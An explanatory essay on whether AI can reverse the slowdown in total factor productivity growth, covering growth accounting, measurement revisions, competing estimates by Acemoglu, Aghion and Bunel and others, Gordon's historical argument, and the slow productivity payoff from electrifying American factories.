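# Can AI reverse the slowdown in total factor productivity growth, and how long would the gains take to appear?

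## What total factor productivity measures, and how its growth slowed

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. When it rises, the same workers with the same buildings and machines produce more. Most long-run growth in rich countries' incomes comes from TFP growth. TFP has grown slowly in most of those countries since the early 1970s, apart from a revival in the United States between about 1995 and 2004. Economists still disagree about what caused the slowdown.

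Artificial intelligence (AI) has intensified the debate, because software that can write, program and do research might raise the output of a large part of the workforce and speed up invention. People disagree about how much this will raise TFP, and how soon. They disagree partly about the technology, but a surprising amount of the dispute is about accounting.

### Growth accounting

The productivity figure in most news reports is labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more capital, such as equipment, for each hour they work, which economists call "capital deepening". It can also rise because workers have more education or experience, or because someone finds a better way to use the same workers and equipment. This last kind of improvement is total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

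Growth accounting separates these sources. John Fernald and Huiyu Li, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, use the standard equation (Fernald and Li (2022), in *The Impact of COVID on Productivity and Potential Output*), which comes down to this:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + growth of TFP

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Labour means hours worked, adjusted for education and experience. The weights are income shares because, if firms compete and pay each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, an input's share of income equals the percentage rise in output when that input grows by 1%.

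Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, capital's share is one third, and the workforce is no better educated than before. Capital then contributes 4/3 of a percentage point to output growth and hours contribute 2/3, a total of 2 points. The remaining point is TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by 3 − 1 = 2%. Capital per hour grows by 4 − 1 = 3%, and one third of that is 1 point, so capital deepening and TFP each account for half of labour productivity growth.

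The even split slightly overstates capital's contribution, since firms buy machines partly because better technology makes them worth buying. In Robert Solow's growth model, once capital has had time to adjust, TFP growth of 1% brings labour productivity growth of 1 ÷ (1 − α), or 1.5% with these numbers. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, therefore prefer a version of the equation that attributes to TFP the investment it induces, and counts a contribution from capital only where capital grows faster than output. In the example, capital outgrows output by 1 point, which adds half a point to labour productivity growth, and TFP accounts for the other 1.5 points.

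The distinction between labour productivity and TFP matters for AI because building data centres raises capital per hour, and so labour productivity, even if nobody has yet learned to do anything better with them. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, points out that the first build-out of a technology can raise labour productivity almost mechanically, while TFP growth usually takes longer. A rise in output per hour is therefore weak evidence about TFP unless we also know how capital changed.

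### A number nobody observes

Statisticians measure output, hours and capital, but they calculate TFP growth as a residual, the output growth that remains after they subtract the contribution of the inputs. Anything they omit from the inputs or measure wrongly therefore ends up in TFP growth.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), says that TFP reflects technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources. Reallocation can raise TFP without any invention, as when a well-run chain of shops takes customers from badly run ones. TFP also includes measurement errors and the effects of shortages, and *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) repeats an old joke among economists that it is "a measure of our ignorance". The Bureau uses age, sex and education to allow for workers'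 skills, so any skill that does not vary with those three counts as TFP. If firms have enough market power to charge well above cost, the income shares are the wrong weights, and the error also goes into TFP. Fernald and Li give the example of a car factory that cannot get a semiconductor. It still has its workers and machines but produces no cars, so TFP falls.

Measured TFP falls in recessions even when technology has not worsened. Firms keep skilled workers they will need later, even with little for them to do, and they cancel night shifts while the machines stay on the books, so output falls much more than measured inputs. Economists correct for this with a utilisation adjustment. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, bases his on weekly hours per worker, which are easy to observe, unlike effort and machine hours. A firm that wants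 to keep costs down will increase all three together when demand is strong, so he uses changes in hours per worker, with a separate coefficient for each industry, to estimate changes in effort and machine hours.

Adjusting for utilisation can change the sign of a year's TFP growth. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, which uses Fernald's method, TFP rose by 1.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026 before the adjustment and fell by 0.4% after it. The adjusted series still includes the effects of market power and reallocation, because the quarterly data are not detailed enough to remove them. Over a decade or more, the swings in utilisation mostly cancel out. Baily and colleagues note that the adjusted and unadjusted figures show much the same American revival in the 1990s.

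Estimates of TFP growth are also subject to revision. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth in private business by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.5%, after new data came in on output and hours (*Revised total factor productivity 2024*, 2025). By March 2026 it had raised the estimate to 1.6%. The first estimate for any year is rough partly because it uses six broad types of capital, while later estimates use 90.

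Revisions to figures for the more distant past can be much larger. Fernald and colleagues compared successive versions of EU KLEMS, the main database for comparing productivity across European countries. Germany's annual TFP growth in 1995–2007 was 0.7% in the 2009 version, 1.7% in the 2019 version and 1.1% in the 2021 version. New estimates of how fast German capital had grown account for most of the change between the 2009 and 2021 versions. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two countries, or a single good year, may therefore reflect only measurement error.

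### Two slowdowns and a revival

The American record is the longest and most consistent. A Federal Reserve table of Fernald's data, as of June 2017, covers the business sector from 1948 to 2016 using a single method. The first row of figures shows average annual growth in per cent, and the other three show how many percentage points each source contributed.

| Measure | 1948–1973 | 1974–1995 | 1996–2003 | 2004–2016 |
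|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 3.21 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 1.30 |
| TFP | 2.08 | 0.53 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| Capital deepening | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| Labour quality | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The pattern holds through the last three years before the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs* shows average growth of 0.4% a year over 2005–18 (MFP, or multifactor productivity, is another name for TFP). The Bureau's 2026 release shows 0.6% for 2007–19.

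TFP growth fell by three quarters in the early 1970s, recovered most of the way in the mid-1990s, and fell again about a decade later to almost exactly its rate before the recovery. The common description of a long decline in productivity growth is therefore misleading. The first fall was abrupt. By the Bureau's figures, TFP grew by 2.0% a year in 1960–73 and did not grow at all in 1973–81. TFP doubles in about 34 years at the post-war rate, but would take nearly 140 years to double at 0.5% a year.

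Slower TFP growth also accounts for most of both slowdowns in labour productivity growth. It explains about nine tenths of the first. For the second, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) attributes about 65% to TFP and about a third to weaker capital deepening, which matches the table. Fernald and colleagues attribute all of it to TFP. The two accounts agree more than these figures suggest, since slower TFP growth gave firms less reason to invest and so caused much of the shortfall in investment.

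The second fall in American TFP growth began before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis, a popular explanation, cannot have caused it. TFP grew more slowly between the end of 2004 and the end of 2007 than it did from 2007 to 2019.

Fernald and Li describe this history as switching between normal, slow periods and exceptional, fast ones. They cite statistical work estimating that either kind of period has an expected length of about 15 years. In the simplest version of this idea, knowing how long a slow period has lasted doesn't help predict when it will end. They add that neither economists nor statisticians have a good record of predicting the switches. That record is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of AI's effect.

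The second slowdown also occurred in Europe. Fernald and colleagues study the market economy, which excludes government, health, education and real estate because their output is hard to compare across countries. American TFP in this sector rose by 14% between 1995 and 2007 but by only 2% in the next twelve years. TFP growth also dropped sharply in Germany and turned negative in Britain and France. Italy and Spain had been falling behind the United States since the 1990s, with TFP going from 85% of the American level in 1995 to 70% in 2018. In more recent data, TFP picked up after 1995 in Germany, France and Britain by an amount comparable to the American pickup, contrary to older studies which held that Europe had missed the computer boom. In Germany and France, weaker contributions from capital and labour quality had hidden the pickup.

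Japan is easiest to compare on labour productivity. Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2021), in *Why is Productivity slowing down?*, found that labour productivity growth fell by between 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points after 2005 in five advanced economies, including Japan. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that output per hour in 2024 was about three quarters of the American level in the European Union and slightly under two thirds in Japan. Both have room to catch up, but the slowdown in American productivity growth limits how much they can gain this way, and catching up does not help the United States itself.

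### Why growth slowed

Nobody has a settled account of the 1970s. Baily and colleagues, who run through oil prices, regulation, weaker research spending and the completion of the interstate highways, call the reasons for the break "puzzling". Four broader explanations recur in the literature:

- The great inventions ran their course. Robert Gordon argues that much of what arrived between 1870 and 1970, such as sewers and clean water, could raise productivity only once.
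- Ideas became harder to find, so that each further gain takes more research than the last.
- Business dynamism fell. Labour and capital now move more slowly from weak firms to strong ones, and the firms behind the frontier no longer keep up with those on it.
- Statisticians mismeasure output, and growth is better than it looks.

The slowdown of the 2000s is easier to trace than the earlier one. Baily and colleagues show that TFP growth in the American computer and electronics industry fell from 10.3% a year in 1995–2004 to 2.2% in 2004–23. Manufacturing as a whole contributed about half of all TFP growth from 1987 to 2004 and has contributed none since. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* attributes over 80% of the fall in labour productivity growth to manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade, which together account for 28% of business hours. It explains the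 fall by some mixture of slower progress in information technology and less dynamism among the firms that make or depend on it. These accounts don't rule each other out, and the first three could easily all be true.

Mismeasurement differs from the other explanations because, if it were right, there would be no slowdown to reverse. The measurement problems are real. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) gives the example of free video calls replacing paid long-distance calls, which makes people better off but lowers measured output. When a new phone is better than last year's, statisticians have to decide how much of its price reflects quality and how much reflects inflation, and if they allow too little for quality, they understate real output. Nobody is sure how to measure the output of a hospital or a law firm. Firms also spend heavily on intangible capital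 (lasting assets without physical form, such as training, data and redesigned processes), and national accounts treat much of this spending as a running cost.

The statistics therefore miss some growth, but this can explain the slowdown only if they miss much more than they used to. If true TFP growth had continued at 1.8% a year after 2003, compounding implies that the statistics for 2016 would omit about 15% of business output. That would be in addition to whatever they already omitted in the 1990s, when computers were improving rapidly and were just as hard to measure.

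Fernald and colleagues, reviewing work by Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf and by Chad Syverson, report little evidence that mismeasurement worsened. Baily and colleagues likewise judge that neither the timing nor the size of the measurement problems fits the slowdown of the 2000s. Goldin and colleagues give mismeasurement somewhat more weight, including it among several causes that together explain much of the slowdown. Counting more intangible assets does not support the mismeasurement explanation either. When Fernald and colleagues compared TFP growth over 1999–2017 with and without a much wider list of these assets, the wider list made growth only modestly higher in Germany, France and Britain, and no higher in the United States. The wider list adds to output, because firms have to produce these assets, but it also adds to capital. The two effects roughly offset each other over a long period,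 though they may not while a new technology is arriving and intangible investment is rising fast. The evidence suggests that mismeasurement hides some growth in every period but explains only a small part of the slowdown.

### What a reversal would be

Economists who expect much from AI usually call it a general-purpose technology. The term comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who in 1992 defined such technologies by three traits: people use them throughout the economy, they keep improving, and they prompt inventions that build on them. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples. The National Academies argue that AI has all three traits.

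The path of TFP also depends on whether a technology has a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect raises productivity once. If a technology makes the economy 10% more productive and takes ten years to spread, TFP growth is about one point a year higher for those ten years, then returns to its old rate, while the 10% gain remains. A growth effect permanently raises the growth rate itself. One extra point a year also adds about 10% after ten years, but it adds about 64% after fifty, and the gap between the two effects keeps widening.

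A one-time rise in the level of TFP and a permanent rise in its growth rate look identical in the statistics for the first decade. In hindsight, the American revival was a level effect. TFP grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster for eight years than it did before and after, which left it some 11% higher than it would otherwise have been. Around 2000, the faster growth could easily have been mistaken for a permanent change. Fernald and colleagues interpret information technology as a general-purpose technology that boosted growth for a time.

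"Reversing the slowdown" can therefore mean several things, which would require very different contributions from AI. Repeating 1996–2003 would take a level effect of around 11% within a decade. Repeating 1948–73 would take TFP growth of about 2% for a generation, by the end of which TFP would be nearly 50% higher than on the slow path. A single technology could conceivably do that, or a series of level effects could, each arriving as the previous one's boost to growth faded. In the strictest sense, a reversal would be a growth effect, which raises the growth rate permanently. A forecast that AI will "boost growth by half a point" over ten years is compatible with any of these, which is one reason people who quote the same number can disagree about what it means.

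There are three main views of how AI will affect productivity. The first is that AI will bring a small, one-time rise in the level of productivity, because it will do only a modest share of the economy's tasks usefully and at low cost. The second is that the gain will be large but late, as it was with electricity and computers, because firms must first reorganise their work around the technology. The third, which the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek have examined most closely, is that AI could automate production and research so fully that growth keeps accelerating.

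## The view that AI will add little

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, makes the most precise case for a small gain. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates that AI will raise American TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This would be a one-time rise in the level of TFP, adding less than 0.07 percentage points a year to its growth over the decade. Repeating the revival of 1996–2003 would take a gain about 17 times as large.

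Robert Gordon of Northwestern University reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the great inventions.

### From a cheaper task to a richer economy

Acemoglu treats production as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's question or checking an invoice. AI can take over a task or help a worker do it faster. Either way the task becomes cheaper, and we need to know how much that adds to the output of the whole economy.

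Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, implies that when AI makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy's costs multiplied by the percentage saving on them. Suppose an economy spends $100 on production, including $5 on tasks that AI affects. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14%, the same output costs 70 cents less. The economy can then produce about 0.7% more from the same inputs, which is the gain in TFP.

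The reasoning behind the theorem is short. Write c for the cost of doing a task once and y for the number of times the economy does it, so that total cost C is the sum of c × y over all tasks. Hold wages and other input prices fixed, and let AI lower c for one task. Total cost falls directly, by y times the drop in c. It could also fall indirectly, because producers will now use more of the cheap task and less of the others. But if they had already chosen the cheapest mix, small changes in the mix barely affect total cost, so the indirect effect drops out. Dividing by C gives:

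percentage fall in total cost = (c × y ÷ C) × percentage fall in c

The term in brackets is the task's share of total cost. In a competitive economy total cost equals the value of output, so this is also the task's share of GDP.

The theorem implies that an impressive technology can have little effect on the economy as a whole. If AI halves the cost of something on which the economy spends 0.1% of its income, TFP rises by 0.05%.

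### The four inputs

To apply the theorem, Acemoglu needs the share of GDP that AI affects and the average saving there. He splits each of these in two:

TFP gain over ten years = GDP share of exposed tasks × share of those that are profitable to automate × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

*AI and Growth* (2024), by the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, reworks the estimate. They explain that a task counts as exposed if AI could significantly reduce the time it takes. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks this way in 2023, and the exposed ones made up 19.9% of GDP.

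Many exposed tasks aren't worth automating, because the system would cost more than the labour it saves. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, which is software that interprets images, and found that at current costs American firms would profit from using AI in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu takes his 23% figure from this study.

The 27% saving in labour cost is the average of the gains found in two workplace experiments, 40% among professionals using ChatGPT and 14% among customer service staff. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so this saving lowers their total cost by about 14%.

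Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6% of GDP, and 14.4% of that is 0.66%. Acemoglu also used 4.6% and about 14% when he explained the estimate to general readers in Fortune (2024).

He thinks the true gain will be smaller still, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. It is clear whether a customer's problem has been solved, so software can learn from thousands of recorded successes. In other tasks, the right decision depends heavily on context and there are "no objective outcome measures from which to learn successful performance", as he wrote in the abstract of his first draft (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024). He gives medical diagnosis as an example of work where AI could help but would first have to be much more reliable. He expects some of AI's later effects to come from these harder tasks, and expects those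 effects to be weaker.

In that draft the adjustment lowered the estimate from 0.71% to less than 0.55%. A cut of that size would follow if, say, 30% of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them. (The draft put labour's share at 57%, which explains nearly all of the difference between 0.71% and the published 0.66%.)

### The same formula with other numbers

Aghion and Bunel put their own inputs into Acemoglu's formula and got a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, published in November 2026 by the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, compares the two sets of inputs. The last column below adds what Acemoglu's estimate would be if he took that row's input from Aghion and Bunel and kept his other three.

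| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's estimate with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

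The tenfold gap between Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Acemoglu's arises because three of Aghion and Bunel's inputs are substantially more optimistic and the formula multiplies them together. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for a little under half of the gap and profitability for a third.

Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is also their least well supported. Two studies that rated individual tasks found exposure of about 19% and 20%. Aghion and Bunel instead use a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require and found exposure of around 60% for the United States. Such a measure can class a job as exposed because it requires abilities AI has, even if AI could take over only a small part of the work. The 60% is also not a share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the GDP share is similar. Halving it to 30% and keeping their other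 inputs gives a gain of 3.4%, still five times Acemoglu's figure.

Their argument about profitability is stronger. Using 23% for the whole decade means assuming that AI will get no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues themselves calculated how the share would rise as costs fell. If costs fall by 22% a year, one estimate of the recent decline in the cost of computing, after ten years they will be about a twelfth of their starting level and the profitable share will be around 50%. If they fall by 50% a year, the share will reach about 80%. These figures still describe computer vision, and nobody knows how well they apply to software that writes text and code.

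The disagreement about labour savings is over which experimental results to use. Acemoglu leaves out a trial in which programmers gained 55.8%, because he considers the task it tested too narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it. For customer service, they use the 25% gain that workers reached after a few months, while Acemoglu uses the initial 14%. In both cases, the average is based on two or three experiments.

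Even the larger estimate would not return TFP growth to its 1990s rate. Adding 0.68 points to recent growth of about 0.5% a year gives roughly 1.2%, compared with 1.8% during the revival. Getting the whole 11% within a decade from this formula would take something like Aghion and Bunel's 60% exposure and 40% saving, with 80% of exposed tasks profitable to automate. That combination gives 10.9% over the decade, which is close to the top of the range they consider plausible (0.07 to 1.24 points a year).

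Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate, which uses no information about tasks. They assumed that AI would raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did, which gave an extra 0.8 percentage points a year if AI resembles the American computer boom and 1.3 if it resembles electrification in Europe. Those figures are based on labour productivity, which includes capital deepening, so they overstate the likely gain in TFP growth. Both authors stood by the two estimates in *Ignore the doomsayers*, a later commentary in Arab News.

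### Newer inputs

Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023 and earlier. The tools in the experiments suggested replies or drafts to workers, while current systems can carry out long tasks with little supervision, particularly in software. An exposure rating from 2023 is therefore probably too low for the AI of 2026. It is less clear that the saving per task should be higher, because many of the tasks AI has since become able to do are harder, and Acemoglu expects AI to save less on harder tasks.

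The most recent set of inputs comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Their institute belongs to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but they describe three scenarios and decline to say how likely each one is. The Stone Center has translated the scenarios into terms close to Acemoglu's. Labour's share is 60% in all three, and the gains accumulate over six years.

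| Scenario | Tasks affected | Share of that work done with AI | Fall in cost where AI does or assists the work | TFP gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% |

The modest scenario reaches roughly Acemoglu's estimate four years sooner. The extreme scenario exceeds the gain from the whole American revival, and in less time. So two years of progress in AI haven't narrowed the range and may have widened it, because values that would have looked fanciful in 2023 are now worth modelling.

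Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers about AI's abilities and use were close to the substantial scenario. The survey measured what people expect rather than any of the inputs.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, have tried to improve both Acemoglu's method and his numbers. They start with his procedure and add a model of how gains in one industry affect the others. They estimate that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to the abstract quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か*, a Japanese economics blog. The low end of that range is more than four times Acemoglu's figure.

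### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem, which Acemoglu used to reach his low estimate, slightly overstates AI's effect, at least in a model where cheap tasks are a poor substitute for expensive ones. The theorem is exact only for small changes. When AI makes a task much cheaper, the task's share of spending changes, and the share that Acemoglu started from becomes the wrong weight. Korinek and colleagues' full model tracks these changes. In their extreme scenario, multiplying the four inputs gives 14.4%, while the full model gives 13.4%. In the modest scenario, the two results are almost identical.

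The omissions matter more. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the four ways Acemoglu accepts that AI could raise productivity: automating more tasks, making workers better at the tasks they keep, improving the machines that already do automated work, and creating new tasks and products. His formula covers only the first two. An AI system that improved existing factory robots, or made a new kind of medical service possible, would add nothing to the 0.66%, because neither would save on a task that people do today.

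This makes the estimate odd, because Acemoglu regards new tasks as the most valuable thing AI could bring. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports him saying that letting workers do what they previously could not is "the real pathway to true human complementarity". Acemoglu doubts that the leading AI companies are working towards it. He may be right, but this is a judgement about what companies will choose to build, and Hulten's theorem has no bearing on it.

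The formula also omits any speedup in research. Aghion and Bunel call their own estimate a lower bound because it leaves this out. In their account, producing goods more cheaply raises only the level of productivity, while a better way of producing ideas could raise its long-run growth rate.

Over a single decade, though, leaving out AI's effect on research may make little difference. In Korinek and colleagues' model, that effect raises TFP by well under 1% by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because researchers still have to do physical work such as running experiments, and because new ideas add to the existing stock only slowly. They say this is probably an underestimate, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. Still, the result suggests that critics who argue for a much larger figure over the next few years will have to show that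 most of it comes from ordinary production.

Some of the omitted factors would lower the estimate. In Aghion and Bunel's account, the dominance of a few very large firms eventually discouraged new competitors and helped to end the computer boom. They point out that with AI the same firms are dominant from the start and already control much of the data and computing power it needs.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026

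Acemoglu has barely changed his estimates. In the June 2026 interview with Lichtenberg, he expected AI to raise TFP by roughly 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated. He expected GDP to rise more, by 1% or 1.5%, because firms invest more when technology improves.

His main argument is now about what AI can do. He says that most research on AI and productivity looks at well-defined tasks with a clear context, which are not typical of the economy, and that current models fail where human judgement matters most. He says that automation on the scale optimists expect would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and he doubts that it is near. Hemmadi (2026), in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*, reports his view that widespread automation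 will not arrive in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Acemoglu calls AI "potentially very important and transformative" in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, which Gans (2026) collected in October. But he also argues there that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence", impressive systems that become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. If so, the hard tasks would stay out of AI's reach for longer than test results suggest.

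So the small estimate depends on AI remaining unreliable at work that requires context, and staying expensive enough that firms use it for only about a twentieth of what they do. According to The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), it would matter to Acemoglu if AI could automate roughly 40% of a typical worker's tasks. That is almost nine times the share in his estimate, and also more than the 30% that Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply.

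The condition about cost looks weaker to me than the one about reliability.

The view that AI will add little in effect assumes that AI will get no cheaper for a decade. Its doubt about hard tasks has a better basis, because the work tested in experiments does differ from the work most people do.

### Gordon and the great inventions

Gordon bases his argument on history, not on an estimate of what AI can do. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he describes the century from 1870 to 1970 as unique. In 1870 most American households carried their own water, lit their rooms with flames and travelled overland by horse or train. By 1970 they had running water, electric light and appliances, cars, telephones, antibiotics and jet travel.

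Much of this, he argues, could happen only once. Travel sped up from the horse to the jet, but airliners today fly no faster than those of the late 1950s. Computers were a major advance, but in his view they mainly changed entertainment, communication and information handling. Their limited reach would explain why the revival in productivity growth they brought was so short.

The 2010s fit this account. Syverson (2026) notes in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that smartphones and cloud computing spread almost everywhere during the decade, yet labour productivity grew only about half as fast as during the revival.

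Gordon adds four "headwinds" that he expects to hold back American incomes whatever inventors do: an ageing population, a plateau in education, rising inequality and government debt. Most of these act on something other than productivity growth, though they are often quoted as reasons to expect it to be low. Ageing reduces the hours worked per person. The plateau in education slows the growth of labour quality, which growth accounting separates from TFP. Inequality affects who receives the income, and debt affects how much of it goes in taxes. All four could persist while TFP growth doubled, so Gordon's case for low TFP growth depends almost entirely on his claim about inventions.

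In the book, published more than six years before ChatGPT's release, Gordon predicted that AI, robots, 3D printing and driverless cars would all bring gradual change. He thought much of firms' use of large data sets served to take customers from one another, which adds little to total output. He has since made a bet, still open, with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that American output per hour will grow by no more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s. One of Brynjolfsson's co-authors declares in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* that the boom has arrived, but he admits under the headline that he should have written "probably".

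Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, is nearly as doubtful as Gordon, for a different reason. He accepts that AI is powerful but argues that it automates a different kind of work than computers and the internet did, and creates a bottleneck that they largely avoided. He thinks the United States would be fortunate if AI matched even the short computer boom.

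The main reply to Gordon is that he has shown only that particular gains, such as those from building the first sewers, cannot recur. It doesn't follow that comparable inventions have run out, and an observer in 1870 could not have listed most of what was coming. Some inventions also make others possible. Aghion and Bunel give the example of better techniques for polishing glass, which led to lenses that revealed microorganisms nobody knew existed. If AI is a tool of this kind, a list of past inventions is little help in estimating how many remain.

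This reply is a good answer to the claim that fast growth can never return, but a weaker one to a ten-year forecast, because discoveries take time to test and turn into products. Aghion and Bunel themselves note that an AI system may propose several million new materials, but someone still has to check in a laboratory which of them work.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far. Gordon and Acemoglu would predict this, but it does not settle the matter in Gordon's favour, because electricity also had a small effect in its early years and later transformed the factory.

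## The view that gains come late: electricity in American factories, 1880 to 1930

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year in the three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year for the next ten years. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990 with his article *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). At the time, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. David wrote in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics", and he argued that economists were judging computers too early.

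The view that AI's gains will be large but late relies heavily on this episode. The episode supports that view only if motors did little for productivity until firms redesigned factories around them, and if the redesign caused much of the growth of the 1920s. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineers' journals and speeches of the time to reconstruct the change inside the factory. He describes four ways of driving machines, which overlapped for decades.

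In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these "line shafts" to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Belts reached the other floors through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through the same holes. All the shafting turned all day, even if most of the machines were idle, and its friction consumed between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in an entire room or building.

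From about 1883, some factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Small firms saved the most this way. Devine reports in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* that small steam engines burned seven to ten pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while the largest burned as little as 1.5. A workshop could buy five horsepower of electricity for roughly what it had paid a man to tend the engine. Electricity also let a mill draw power from a river some distance away. But a large factory with an efficient engine and no cheap water power nearby usually did better with steam.

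In the 1890s manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. A department could stop its shafting when it had no work, or run late without turning the shafts in the rest of the plant. The Morris Safe Company of Massachusetts estimated that its new factory used 20% to 25% less coal than its old one. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's output, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%. Group drive had other benefits that were harder to price. Firms could put related machines together and add wings at odd angles to the main building. A breakdown stopped only one group, and insurers charged less because the floors no longer needed belt holes.

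The last step, which engineers called "unit drive", was to give each machine its own motor and take down the shafting. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive. A group's motor only had to cover the group's average load, since its machines rarely all worked hard at once, but an individual motor had to cover its machine's peak. Unit drive still saved power. When the US Government Printing Office tested 13 presses, individual motors used 12% less electricity per impression than group drive with every press running, and over 40% less with only five running. But the office cared much more that its pressroom's output had risen by 15%. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia professor who collected such reports, said in 1901 that output often rose by 20% or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive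 Works said he would have installed motors "even if they required several times the power".

Replacing belts with electric motors raised output in several ways. With no belts overhead, cranes could carry heavy pieces to any machine, and workers could see their work better. Machines ran at a steadier speed because there were no belts to slip under load. An operator could change speed without leaving his work to shift a belt. Managers could also arrange machines in the order the work reached them.

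To get the most out of that freedom, a firm needed a different building. The most efficient layout was often a line of machines on one level, so that material moved steadily forward. The owner of a multi-storey mill built around a central engine could not get this layout just by buying motors. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, describe how unit drive made single-storey factories practical. These factories were cheaper to build, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and materials moved through them faster, so each dollar of plant produced more.

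### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show when the gains arrived. The productivity columns below set 1899 equal to 100.

| Year | Motors' share of power driving machinery | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1919 and 1929, factories raised their output by 64% while hours fell by 5% and capital grew by only 8%. With a capital share of one third, those figures imply TFP growth of about 5% a year. David and Wright put it at 5.3%, up from 0.2% in the previous decade. They doubt that the First World War created this pattern, because output per hour also grew much faster in the 1920s than in 1899–1914.

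Manufacturing accounted for most of the surge. TFP in the private economy as a whole rose by 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, about the rate of the post-war boom.

The table also shows that motors spread slightly more in the 1910s, when TFP hardly grew, than in the 1920s, when it grew rapidly. So the number of motors can't explain the timing. David attributes it to a change in how firms used motors: most kept to group drive until after the First World War, and unit drive spread in the 1920s.

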